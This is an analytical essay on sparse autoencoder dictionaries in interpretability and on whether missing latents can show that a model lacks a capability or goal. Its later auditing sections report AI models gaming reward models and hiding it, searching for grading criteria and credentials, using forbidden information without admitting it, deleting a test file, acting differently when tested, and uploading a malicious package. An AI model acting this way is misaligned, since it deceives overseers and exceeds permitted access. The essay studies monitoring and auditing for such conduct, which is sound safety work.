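Sparse dictionaries do not have a stated regime of validity. Physicists can give the pressure below which carbon dioxide follows the ideal gas law to within 1%. An equivalent statement for a dictionary would say that a particular behaviour survives, to within a given error, when the dictionary's reconstructions replace the network's activations on a particular kind of text. Researchers could establish this for one behaviour at a time, but they usually report averages such as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which can hide large errors.

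Sparse dictionaries also lack corrections derived from a deeper theory of representation. Researchers can calculate shrinkage from the sparsity penalty, but this corrects an error introduced by the SAE rather than the idealization itself. No theory of neural networks predicts how large the residue should be or how many features should be active at once. The models with curved features are more general, but researchers proposed them because plots of activations showed curves, not because a deeper theory implied them. A good theory of the curves would still leave the residue unexplained, just as adding relativity to Sommerfeld's model left its electron orbits in place.

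Some claims meet the criterion that independent measurements agree, and the best example is the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters. Most individual latents fail it, since fewer than half recurred when Paulo and Belrose changed only the random seed. Even the successful comparisons use activations from the same network, so they are less independent than measurements of exploding stars and the microwave background.

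For most claims, no one has tested whether the result holds without the dictionary. The counting result does, because the averaged activations and the interventions support it without the ten features that led researchers to it. Researchers can also find the refusal direction without a dictionary, by comparing average activations on requests that a model refuses with those on requests that it answers. A researcher who reports a latent for some other concept could try the same comparison. If the result held, it would be more credible, but it would no longer be evidence that the latent is a unit of the network.

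By these criteria, sparse features currently resemble the Bohr atom more than the ideal gas. They have had striking successes in selected cases, though none as precise as Sommerfeld's formula, and they fail persistently elsewhere. Researchers do not agree on which part of the model is responsible for the successes.

### Limits of the precedents

Engineers can read and change every weight in a neural network, so Luo and Chua's point that scientists never have a complete description of their target does not apply to these systems. Physicists had no such access to the aether or the early universe. Interpretability researchers may therefore be able to discover much faster than physicists did that a proposed entity does not exist.

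However, a complete description of a system is not a deeper theory of it. Someone could know the position and velocity of every molecule in a room, and the laws of motion, without knowing that the pressure depends on little more than temperature and density. Statistical mechanics explains why almost all the other details cancel out and how large an error the rest can cause. No existing theory does this for a network's representations, so researchers who have every weight still can't calculate which details a dictionary can safely leave out.

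Physicists also benefit from studying uniform objects. All hydrogen atoms are alike, so a correction that works in one laboratory works in every other. Neural networks differ from one another, and researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer. If they established a regime of validity for one dictionary, they would have to check it again for the next.

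## When an idealization stops describing the network

Even if researchers knew exactly where conclusions drawn from a dictionary hold, they would still have to decide what the dictionary is about. It might describe the network inexactly, describe an imaginary network that resembles the real one, or only show what some network could do. Different evidence would refute each of these claims.

### A description or a second system

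Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, draws the distinction mentioned earlier between an approximation, which describes the target system inexactly, and an idealization, which is a second system that stands in for it. The second system may be real or fictitious, and only some of its properties need to resemble the target's. Suppose that a body falls from rest through air that resists it in proportion to its speed. After t seconds its speed is

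v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the resistance. If k is 0.1 per second, the speed after one second is 9.3 m/s, and the simpler formula v = gt gives 9.8. "The speed is roughly gt" is an approximation, because it is about the body in the air. It becomes an idealization when someone introduces another body that falls in a vacuum, where v = gt is exactly true.

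Dropping the second system and keeping the formula turns an idealization back into an approximation. The reverse step can fail, sometimes because the second system doesn't exist. A colony of bacteria grows approximately exponentially, and the approximation improves as the colony gets larger, because it matters less that bacteria come in whole numbers. But an infinite colony does not grow exponentially, since the law would reduce to infinity equals infinity. In other cases, the second system exists but has the wrong properties. As a ball of radius 1 stretches in one direction without limit, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2.36, but the infinite cylinder it becomes has a ratio of 2.

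Norton uses this to dispute the view, which Rice defends, that explanations of phase changes need an infinite system. Norton argues that renormalization relies only on the values that large finite systems approach, so physicists don't need the infinite system.

The statement that a dictionary reconstructs a layer to within a certain error is an approximation. To use the dictionary as an idealization, researchers need a second network whose activations are exactly sums of latents. They create one whenever they run the later layers on reconstructions. This network shares only some properties with the original, and for GPT-4 it was much worse at predicting text. Norton points out that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block to show how the block stacks, but not whether it floats. A network that runs on reconstructions might similarly stand in for the original on some tasks but not others.

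Elhage and colleagues had a different second system in mind, an imagined larger network without interference. Training larger and larger dictionaries doesn't necessarily lead to that network, because the dictionaries can end up as a copy of the data. The error then goes to zero, but the resulting system is the wrong one, much as the stretched ball turns into a cylinder with the wrong ratio. Better reconstruction improves the approximation, but it doesn't by itself bring researchers closer to the idealization they want.

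### Some features and all features

People who use the same dictionary may also disagree about how much of the network it could describe. The weak feature hypothesis, which is the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, is that a network represents some concepts as directions in its activations. The strong feature hypothesis is that a network represents everything this way, and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. If the strong hypothesis is true, a large enough dictionary of features would describe the network completely, so a missing feature only means that the dictionary is incomplete. If only the weak hypothesis is true, some of what the network does may be impossible to describe with any dictionary of this kind.

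The evidence for the weak hypothesis is good. Researchers have found directions for languages, places, sentiment and much else, and many of these directions affect the output. Finding more of them doesn't favor the strong hypothesis over the weak one, because both predict that a search for a direction for French will succeed. If understandable directions accounted for only 30% of what a network represents, a published list of the hundred clearest latents would be just as impressive as if the figure were 100%. A random sample of latents would be more informative, as would a full account of what the latents leave unexplained.

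Some research methods also assume the strong hypothesis. Researchers often judge a latent by whether the texts that activate it have something obvious in common. A program may use a variable to count how many times a loop has run, and it would be hard to guess that variable's purpose from the program's inputs. If a network had a direction for a similar internal counter, the direction could be a good unit of the computation and still get a low interpretability score. Researchers at Anthropic suggested that a network might have orders of magnitude more features than the 34 million latents in their dictionary. A common reason to expect this is that models can recall facts for which nobody has found a latent. But this implies that features are missing only if a model needs a separate direction for each fact it knows, which is part of the strong hypothesis.

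*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a known exception to the linear picture in small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks encode each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's order of magnitude, so the same direction carries information about several positions. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored nonlinearly in a large pretrained language model. This gives the linear picture some support, though most of the searches they review looked only for linear structure.

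### Models of no particular network

Some models never describe a particular system, and that is not a flaw. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, add this kind of idealization to Weisberg's three. Their main example concerns animals that compete for food or mates without fighting to the death. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price asked whether selection between individuals could produce this restraint, which biologists then usually attributed to selection between groups.

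In their model, hawks fight until they win or get hurt, and doves retreat from any fight. Let V be the value of the prize and C the cost of an injury. Two hawks gain (V − C)/2 each on average, a hawk takes V from a dove, and two doves gain V/2 each. If p is the share of hawks, the two strategies do equally well when

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

which gives p = V/C. If an injury costs five times what the prize is worth, the population settles at 20% hawks, and only 4% of contests are between two hawks. So selection between individuals is enough to make serious fights rare.

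The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually and pairs off at random. Rohwer and Rice argue that this is not Galilean idealization, because removing those assumptions would not make the model serve its purpose any better. It is not minimalist idealization either, because the model shows that individual selection could have caused restraint without identifying what did cause it in any actual species. They call such a model explanatory because it justifies true beliefs that help answer a question about why something happens, but they deny that it is an explanation of any real case.

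*Toy Models of Superposition* is most convincing as a demonstration of what is possible. Elhage and colleagues showed with tiny networks that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are rare. This answered the objection that a network couldn't represent more features than it has dimensions. The hawk-dove model in biology similarly answered the objection that restraint in animal fights requires selection between groups.

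The experiment did not show that any language model works like this. The researchers supplied the features, so they could not test whether networks have features. A language model receives text and has to learn whatever units it uses. To show that a language model actually works this way, researchers need observations of it that would be surprising if it didn't. For example, if two features have overlapping directions, the model should make a predictable kind of mistake when both are present.

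### Separating idealization from deception

Unlike the toy networks, sparse dictionaries are supposed to describe a particular network. Sullivan proposes a framework for deciding whether the distortions in such a description are acceptable. She starts with an unacceptable distortion in a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads, which the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only 5 kilometres, but it let nitrogen from farms travel much further.

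Suppose a nature reserve lies 8 kilometres from both a motorway and a farm, and receives 10 units of nitrogen from each. The model would assign 10 units to the farm and none to the motorway. The assumption behind this could be harmless for estimating pollution beside a road. But the model informed a dispute over who was responsible for the pollution, and it overstated the farms' share. RIVM later removed the assumption.

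Sullivan's framework asks about five things:

- the purpose of the explanation
- the idealization practice, such as minimalist idealization, and what justifies it for that purpose
- the ideals behind the practice, such as isolating the difference-makers
- the rules that turn those ideals into a test
- the way people who rely on the explanation see it presented

An idealization fails if any of these is inadequate or if they don't fit together. For minimalist idealization, Sullivan considers several rules. Under one, the simplified model must give the same output as the original for every input. Under another, removing everything the explanation omits as irrelevant must not change the original's decision. Under a looser rule, either condition need only hold with high enough probability, which might be good enough for finding bugs but not for telling someone why a model rejected their loan application.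 She judges that the leading methods for explaining single decisions, including LIME, are at risk of failing. In one comparison, the best of these methods approached only 85% agreement with the original model.

For a sparse dictionary, following the first rule means running the network on reconstructions and comparing outputs. The second is more demanding than ordinary ablation because researchers have to remove the residue along with the latents they consider irrelevant. Presentation also matters, because someone who reads the label "refusal" on a web page has no way of knowing which refusals the latent misses, whereas physicists who use the ideal gas law generally know when it fails.

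A dictionary can also bias a comparison between causes, as the nitrogen model did. An SAE trained on general text may have a latent for polite phrasing and none for refusal. If someone used it to compare how much each contributed to a reply, they would measure some effect from politeness, while refusal's contribution would be left in the reconstruction error. A low average error would not prevent this, because the omission affects only one of the two causes being compared.

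### Swapping one variable at a time

Causal abstraction lets researchers test by experiment whether a description fits the network. According to Geiger and colleagues, a network implements an algorithm if there is a suitable translation between the network's states and the algorithm's variables under which corresponding interventions have corresponding effects.

One of their examples is a puzzle with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and finally compares the two results. To test whether a network does the same, researchers choose two inputs:

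| Input | Left pair | Right pair | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | circle, circle | square, triangle | no |
| Source | star, square | star, star | no |

They run the algorithm on the base but replace its result for the right pair with the result from the source. Both pairs now count as matching, so the algorithm outputs "yes". Then they make the equivalent swap in the network by copying the part of the activation that supposedly stores the right pair's result from the source to the base, and let the network finish. If it also outputs "yes", the network and the algorithm agree on this swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two agree. Guessing would give about 50% here.

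This test is stricter than steering because the algorithm predicts a particular answer for each pair of inputs and the copied values come from the network's own activations. But researchers first have to find the right part of the activation. In the network trained on this puzzle, no set of neurons corresponded to the algorithm's variables, but a rotation of the activation space revealed directions that did. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the usual method, distributed alignment search, which rotates both activations, copies some coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation to make the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible, and leaves the network unchanged.

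### When agreement comes too easily

A method that searches for agreement between a network and an algorithm may find it even when the network doesn't use the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm matches every network that solves the task. One assumption is that no two inputs produce the same activation, so each activation identifies its input. The translation can then work like a lookup table, choosing for each swap an activation that makes the network give the required answer. In that case the translation is carrying out the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer.

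Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that this can happen. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible nonlinear translation, the agreement was perfect even for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. When the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, the agreement was low. So a translation should work on new kinds of input before anyone treats it as evidence.

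A simpler response is to allow only linear translations, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does. In the experiments with names, linear translations came close to full agreement only for the fully trained model, and agreement rose roughly in line with the model's own ability. But this restriction does not remove the problem, because *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear translation can join two directions that are unrelated in the network.

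In one thought experiment, a language model chooses "is" or "are" correctly. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The first number of an activation is this neuron's value, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The second is the value along the direction that controls the verb, where a positive value produces "are". "The man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), so the model correctly continues both with "is".

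Next, we swap the component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). Copying it from the woman's sentence to the man's changes (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), so the model writes "are". Copying it the other way changes (1, −0.5) to (0, −1.5), so the model writes "is". Both results fit a false algorithm in which "woman" takes a plural verb. We can tell the algorithm is false because the unmodified model writes "the woman is". This check doesn't work when the false algorithm gives the right answers on ordinary inputs. Sutter and colleagues found such parasite features in language models trained on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

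SAE latents could have the same fault, because the encoder direction used to detect a feature is separate from the decoder direction researchers add to steer the network. Correctly predicting the effects of interventions is therefore necessary for a faithful description but not sufficient.

### A latent called "chess"

Suppose an SAE has a latent labeled "chess". Adding its direction to the activations raises the share of continuations that mention chess from 1% to 60%, while random directions of the same length have no effect. Of the tokens that activate the latent, 70% are in passages about chess and 30% in passages about hospital waiting lists. When researchers retrain the SAE with another seed, no latent in the new dictionary has a dot product of 0.7 or more with the chess latent.

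The steering result shows that the direction affects the output. This is slight evidence for the weak feature hypothesis and no evidence for the strong one. The strength of the evidence also depends on how far the researchers moved the activation. If passages about chess normally move it by 4 units in this direction and the researchers added 40, they have learned what the network does in a state it may never reach without intervention. They should repeat the test by swapping the activation's value along this direction between real passages, which keeps the change within the normal range.

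The activations on hospital passages are neither small nor random, so researchers can ignore them only if they don't affect the network's output. If setting the latent to zero on those passages makes the network slightly less likely to mention chess, the network was treating waiting lists as if they were related to chess. This error would support the claim that the latent represents chess, because Geiger and colleagues hold that a part of a system represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. If the network instead becomes less likely to write about people waiting for their turn, the latent has a real role, but its label should be something like "taking turns". If nothing changes over a wide range of passages, the hospital activations are probably an artefact of the dictionary, although other latents might be compensating for the loss.

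The missing match in the second dictionary is also ambiguous. Suppose that this dictionary has three latents at right angles whose dot products with the chess direction are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.53. None passes the usual test for a match. But the squares of the three numbers add up to 1, so the chess direction lies entirely within the space that the latents span. Researchers can therefore combine the three latents to push the network along the same direction, with the same effect. The new seed changed how the dictionary divides that space, but not how the network responds to the direction. If the second dictionary has no such combination, the direction's effect is still real, but the only reason to treat the direction as a unit is that one training run produced it.

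Whether the latent is good enough also depends on its purpose, as Sullivan would insist. It works for making the network write about chess. As a chess detector, it would be wrong three out of ten times it is active, and nobody has yet counted the chess passages it misses. Labeling it just "chess" would mislead an auditor, regardless of the other test results.

### Realism, instrumentalism and a position between them

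A realist about features thinks that the network contains definite units, which a dictionary can identify correctly or incorrectly. The best argument for this view comes from generalization. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network can succeed on new inputs only by exploiting regularities in its training data, and that it develops internal structure as it learns to do this. This structure exists whether or not anyone looks for it, so an explanation can be right or wrong about it. They therefore distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one that also goes through the same intermediate steps.

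For a realist, the chess latent is a poor measurement of something that exists. Realists about caloric can argue similarly. Norton describes a reading in which "caloric" referred to heat all along, but only in situations where no heat turns into work. The realist argument is weakest when it infers features from structure, because generalization shows that a network contains some structure, but not that this structure consists of directions that each have one meaning.

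Instrumentalists treat a dictionary as a tool for predicting and controlling the network, and think it is pointless to ask whether its units are real. The best argument for this view is that dictionaries with different units can be equally accurate and each be useful for something, so no evidence seems able to show which one is true. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) support part of this argument in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, where they reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. A larger dictionary may split one latent into several, which worries researchers but is a problem only if there is a single correct division. Williams and colleagues would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

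They are not strict instrumentalists, however. They compare networks to living things, in which the firing of a neuron and the opening of its ion channels are both real mechanisms at different levels. A strict instrumentalist would keep the chess latent for steering, drop it for detection and ask nothing further. But that view gives no reason to expect the latent to keep working on unfamiliar text. Someone who thinks the network really uses the direction has a reason, though it may be mistaken.

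In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik suggests a position between the two. She argues that idealizations help us understand because they are false. Removing true but distracting details exposes a pattern. Game theory can show why both bacteria and governments cooperate, and adding the genetics of bacteria would hide what the two cases have in common. But she still requires some accuracy. The assumption that gas particles don't interact can be plainly false, as long as the gas law that depends on it is approximately true of real gases.

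On this view, "the network has a chess feature" can be a convenient falsehood as long as it leads to a true statement about what depends on what. For example, on a stated range of texts, moving the activation along the feature's direction by a normal amount makes chess more likely in the output. The dictionary stops describing the network when such statements are false of the network, however small the reconstruction error is. Researchers have to specify the statement before they test it. Otherwise they could excuse any failure as part of the idealization, and Sullivan warns against declaring an idealization successful by fiat.

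The intermediate view best fits the current evidence, which is much stronger for particular effects than for particular units. If the chess latent passed the test of swaps between real passages and the second dictionary reproduced its effect, researchers could say that the network uses this direction when it writes about chess. To call the latent a unit of the network, they would also need evidence that later layers treat this direction differently from other directions in the same space.

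## From missing features to missing capabilities or goals

A researcher who studies a "chess" latent starts with a latent and asks what it does. An auditor who wants to know whether a network would deceive its users starts with a possible capability or goal, looks for it in the dictionary, and may find nothing. To conclude that the network lacks the capability or goal, which we can call X, the auditor needs five premises:

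1. The dictionary is complete for X, so if the network represents X, some latent corresponds to it.
2. The network represents X as one direction.
3. The latent's label is right, so the auditor would recognize it.
4. The inputs tested would have called on X.
5. The residue does not carry X.

If all five premises hold and the auditor finds no active latent for X, the network lacks X. An auditor who reads the labels without running any tests doesn't need the premise about inputs but depends even more on the labels.

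### Concepts that large dictionaries miss

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, so a missing latent did not mean that the model didn't know the borough.

The more often text mentioned a particular city, animal, food or chemical element, the more likely a dictionary was to have a latent for it. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. The largest dictionary had about 12 million in use, so it probably lacked a latent for anything mentioned much less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion latents in use to be likely to have one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

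Deception in general is not rare in text, and the researchers easily found latents for secrecy, betrayal and biding one's time. But an auditor may be looking for something much more specific, such as a tendency to weaken the security of code written for one customer. The dictionary's training text might contain no mention of that tendency.

The researchers also pointed out that several latents can jointly represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. The reconstruction may therefore contain more information than is apparent from the list of labels, but the search is also less reliable. A plan to hide a failed test from a user might appear only as latents for tests, failure and discretion, which are also active in innocent conversations.

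### Tests that don't call on the goal

Even a correctly labelled latent can be inactive when its concept is present. Absorption can keep a general "deception" latent from activating on the kinds of deception that have a more specific latent. A network might also pursue a goal only in circumstances that the tests don't reproduce, such as when nothing suggests that anyone is checking.

Anthropic measured part of this problem in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's abilities and safety. The company used an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations in words, to look for signs that Mythos Preview was treating a conversation as a test. Based on these descriptions and the model's own remarks, it found such signs in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary internal coding sessions.

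Anthropic also suppressed directions associated with being tested or monitored. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse, but the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. A latent's inactivity during an audit is therefore weaker evidence about normal use than one would infer from the number of tests alone.

### One per cent of the variance

Suppose that an activation has two components, a and c. The first is either 10 or −10, the second is either 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The variance of a is 100 and that of c is 1, so c has about 1% of the total. Later weights compute

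score = 0.1a + 5c

and the network refuses a request if the score is positive. The possible scores are 6, 4, −4 and −6, so c decides the outcome every time.

A dictionary that reproduces a perfectly and omits c has an FVU of about 0.01, which is better than most real dictionaries achieve. Running the network on the dictionary's reconstructions gives scores of 1 and −1, which have the right sign only half the time. Variance measures how much a component changes, but the component's influence also depends on the size of the later weights that multiply it.

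In this example, the test with reconstructions would expose the problem at once. But if c were active on only one token in a million, average performance would hardly change. An auditor would have to run the test on those rare inputs, which is difficult without already knowing what c does.

### Why presence is easier to establish

A claim that a feature is present depends much less on the dictionary than a claim that one is absent. The 2024 dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet included a latent that responded to many kinds of errors in code. Strengthening it on a correct program made the model produce an error message. Setting it to a negative value on a faulty program made the model give the output that the program would have produced without the fault. These experiments support the claim that the model represents code errors in a way that affects its output, and they would support it even if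 the rest of the dictionary were badly wrong.

A claim that something is absent from a network covers the whole network, including whatever the idealization left out. A pressure calculated with the ideal gas law isn't evidence that gas molecules don't attract one another, because that is one of the law's assumptions. Similarly, an auditor can't use a dictionary alone to show that nothing important lies outside it.

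Suppose that one network in ten has X, and that the dictionary has a latent for X in 60% of those networks. In 80% of these cases, the latent responds properly and the auditor recognizes it, and the tests call on X in half of the cases that are left. The search then detects X in only 24% of the networks that have it. Suppose also that the search raises a false alarm in 1% of the networks without X.

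| Result of the search | Chance that the network has X |
|---|---|
| Before the search | 10% |
| Latent for X found and active | 73% |
| Nothing found | 7.9% |
| Nothing found, if the search detected 99% of cases | 0.1% |

So a poor search can provide good evidence that a feature is present but almost no evidence that one is absent. False alarms are also easier to measure than misses. Researchers can estimate false alarms by reading the texts that activate a latent, but to estimate misses they need a fair sample of texts that should have activated it. The Anthropic researchers reported more difficulty estimating misses.

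Researchers can also infer too much from the presence of a latent. Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for AI systems that threaten humanity, and some were active when people asked the model about itself. "Scaling Monosemanticity" warns that this did not mean the model had malicious goals, since it might use such a latent when explaining that it was trained to be harmless. Similarly, a latent for deception is evidence of a goal to deceive only if it helps produce deception.

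### Harmful intent in Gemma

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionaries help to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests contained jailbreaks, text added to get a model to comply with a harmful request. Others were harmless but contained harmful-looking text. The team trained classifiers on about 4,000 examples and tested them on nearly as many from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training examples.

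The score was the chance that a classifier ranks a harmful request above a harmless one. A linear probe on the activations scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier that used a single latent could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 latents could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

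An auditor who looked for one "harmful intent" latent could therefore have concluded that Gemma did not represent harmful intent, even though a probe could easily read this information from its activations. The probe does not show that Gemma uses the information, but a safety monitor could use it whether or not Gemma does.

Sam Marks of Anthropic, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that classifiers built on a few latents don't test whether a dictionary is complete. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers, because what people call "harmful intent" might not depend on only a few of the network's features. This is a good objection to the comparison with small sets of latents, and Smith and colleagues had listed this possibility among their explanations. Another commenter suggested that the network might have its own concept, which matches the human one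 in most cases but not all.

The objection does not apply to a second result, for which Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's complete reconstructions, with no limit on the number of latents. These probes did almost as well as probes on the original activations when the requests were familiar, but on unfamiliar requests the score fell by 0.048 with the public SAE and by 0.039 with the one trained further on chat. The reconstruction had lost information that helped recognize harmful requests in new settings, so the premise about the residue failed for this concept. The auditor would not have noticed this loss from the familiar examples alone.

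Other comparisons make it less likely that harmful intent was just an unlucky choice. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) reports that adding SAE-based classifiers to ordinary ones brought no consistent improvement across many datasets. The same project's summary, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on useful tasks. Even when FVU is low, researchers therefore still need to measure how well a dictionary covers X.

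The latents did help the DeepMind team discover an unexpected flaw in its training data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which led the team to discover that only the harmless training examples contained questions. The team corrected the data before making the final comparison. The finding was a presence claim, which the team could check by reading the examples.

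### Searching for a hidden objective

Anthropic researchers ran a more direct test of auditing in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the automated raters that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using a mixture of SAE latents, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

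This shows that latents can help people find a hidden objective, but it supports SAEs in particular less than it first seems. Marks, who worked on the experiment, later noted that searching the training data by meaning, without any SAE, also did well. In a later study of the same model, researchers gave an automated auditor plain-language descriptions of activations, and the auditor could find the cause of the behaviour without the training data.

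The three successes in four attempts also don't establish a 75% detection rate for other models, because all the teams examined the same model, which had one objective that its trainers had deliberately introduced. If the fourth team had concluded from its failure that the model had no hidden objective, it would have been wrong. To support claims that a model has no hidden objective, researchers would need to test teams on many such models with different objectives, and also on ordinary models so that the teams couldn't assume there was something to find.

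Marks also distinguishes between people who hoped SAEs would lead to "enumerative safety" and people with more modest aims. Enumerative safety means listing everything a network represents and checking that nothing on the list is dangerous, so it requires a nearly complete and accurate dictionary. Marks thinks vague and partial interpretability can already be useful, for example to remove a classifier's reliance on a known irrelevant cue. The failures described here are much more damaging to enumerative safety than to the more modest aims.

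### Feature evidence in system cards

Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview contains both kinds of claim. During the model's training, the company monitored latents for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, selected conversations in which they were unusually active, and set aside those in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. In one remaining conversation, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched a computer's files for the criteria it would be scored on. The files it found confirmed what it had been looking for, so the interpretation did not depend on the latent's label alone.

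When the model searched a running program's memory for access credentials, latents for risky code and data leaks were active. Anthropic concluded that the model represented the action as unsafe, but found no clear evidence that it represented the action as wrong. Strengthening and weakening the "unsafe and risky code" latent both reduced the search for credentials, which could not have been predicted from the latent's label. Strengthening it made the model refuse to continue more often, while weakening it stopped the model from considering that approach.

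In one case, a model was told not to read certain database records. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer to its task, and used the answer without admitting it. No concerning latents were active when it wrote the search, and Anthropic took this absence to suggest that the search was "genuinely accidental". Latents for cheating and for possessing privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared.

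That later activity strengthens the inference because it shows that the dictionary had relevant latents and that they worked in this conversation. However, those latents responded to the model having the answer, and planning to obtain it might involve different ones. The inference would be stronger still if Anthropic had shown that some latent reliably becomes active when the model writes such a search on purpose.

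Anthropic interprets a missing feature differently in another case from the same card. The model deleted a test file, and on about 10% of the tokens the activation verbalizer described thoughts about how a grader would judge this. No SAE features indicated awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suggested that the SAE might be too small to have learned the feature. This is reasonable, although verbalizers can invent details and the company had not tested whether the supposed awareness affected the model's actions. Without the verbalizer, researchers could have mistaken the missing feature for evidence that the model was not thinking about a grader.

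Outside reviewers have used the positive findings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites latents for concealment and manipulation alongside the model's unauthorized actions. This is sound because the actions are evidence that doesn't depend on the dictionary. But the analyses came from several early versions of the model, so they may not describe the released one.

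In June 2026, Anthropic made another presence claim, reporting that its interpretability analyses indicated Claude Mythos 5 was aware when its reckless actions were transgressive. The following month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported "no new concerning alignment properties". This broader absence claim summarized many evaluations, so it should not be read as a conclusion from missing latents.

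Later events show why the range of tests matters for any such claim. Anthropic investigated incidents in cybersecurity evaluations and found recklessness and biased reasoning more serious than the behaviour in its earlier system cards. In the worst case, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", a change it discussed in its August risk report and attributed to greater uncertainty after the incidents. The earlier cards had described milder forms of the same problems, but the earlier tests had not shown how severe they could be.

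### Guarantees about what a description leaves out

Another approach is to prove that the omitted part cannot matter. If later weights w read an activation directly, the residue r can change the score by at most

‖w‖ × ‖r‖

In the example with two components, the weights have a length of about 5 and the residue has a length of 1, so the residue can change the score by at most about 5. A reconstructed score of 8 would guarantee a positive result. The actual reconstructed scores are 1 and −1, which are small enough that the omitted component could reverse their signs.

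Such bounds quickly become useless in a deep network. If each of 20 layers could double an error, the bound would grow about a millionfold, even if the error usually shrank. Greenspan and colleagues propose looking for descriptions in which the influence of fine detail provably shrinks as the description becomes coarser. They call this "separation of scales", and want methods that either guarantee it or at least detect when it fails. Physicists can do this for some materials, but for neural networks Greenspan and colleagues offer only a research programme. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A bound would avoid this only if it covered the error on every relevant input, including untested ones.

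### Grading a claim of absence

Absence claims can still be useful. Doctors rule out diseases with imperfect tests because they know roughly how often each test misses a case. Auditors could do the same if they measured coverage, planted test cases and compared independent methods.

Researchers could measure coverage by listing concepts that the network demonstrably has, similar to X in rarity and kind, and counting how many have a working latent. The London boroughs give such a figure for place names, but applying it to goals would be risky because goals may be harder to find.

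Planted cases test the whole search, including the labels and the choice of inputs. If auditors detect all 20 planted cases, the true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, at the 95% confidence level. They would need about 300 successes in a row to show that the rate is at least 99%. Even then, the result applies to natural cases only if the planted ones resemble them.

A second method can reveal what the first one misses. Suppose that a dictionary finds 40 genuine cases of concealment, a separate method finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The dictionary has found two thirds of the second method's cases. If the methods miss cases independently, there are about 60 in all, including about 10 that neither found. If both miss the same kind of case, the true number is higher. This is a real risk for methods that use the same activations, so it helps to include one that uses behaviour or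 training data.

How reliable the search must be depends on what someone will do with the answer, as Sullivan's emphasis on purpose implies, but the claim should always specify the behaviour, the inputs, the layers and dictionary examined, the detection rate, and the tests of the residue. Suppose a monitor detects 290 of 300 planted attempts to hide failed tests, raises no false alarms, and finds nothing in 50,000 ordinary coding sessions. If the planted attempts are representative, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that such attempts occur in fewer than about one in 16,000 sessions of this kind. The auditor would also need evidence about situations those sessions did not include to say that the network has no goal of hiding its failures.
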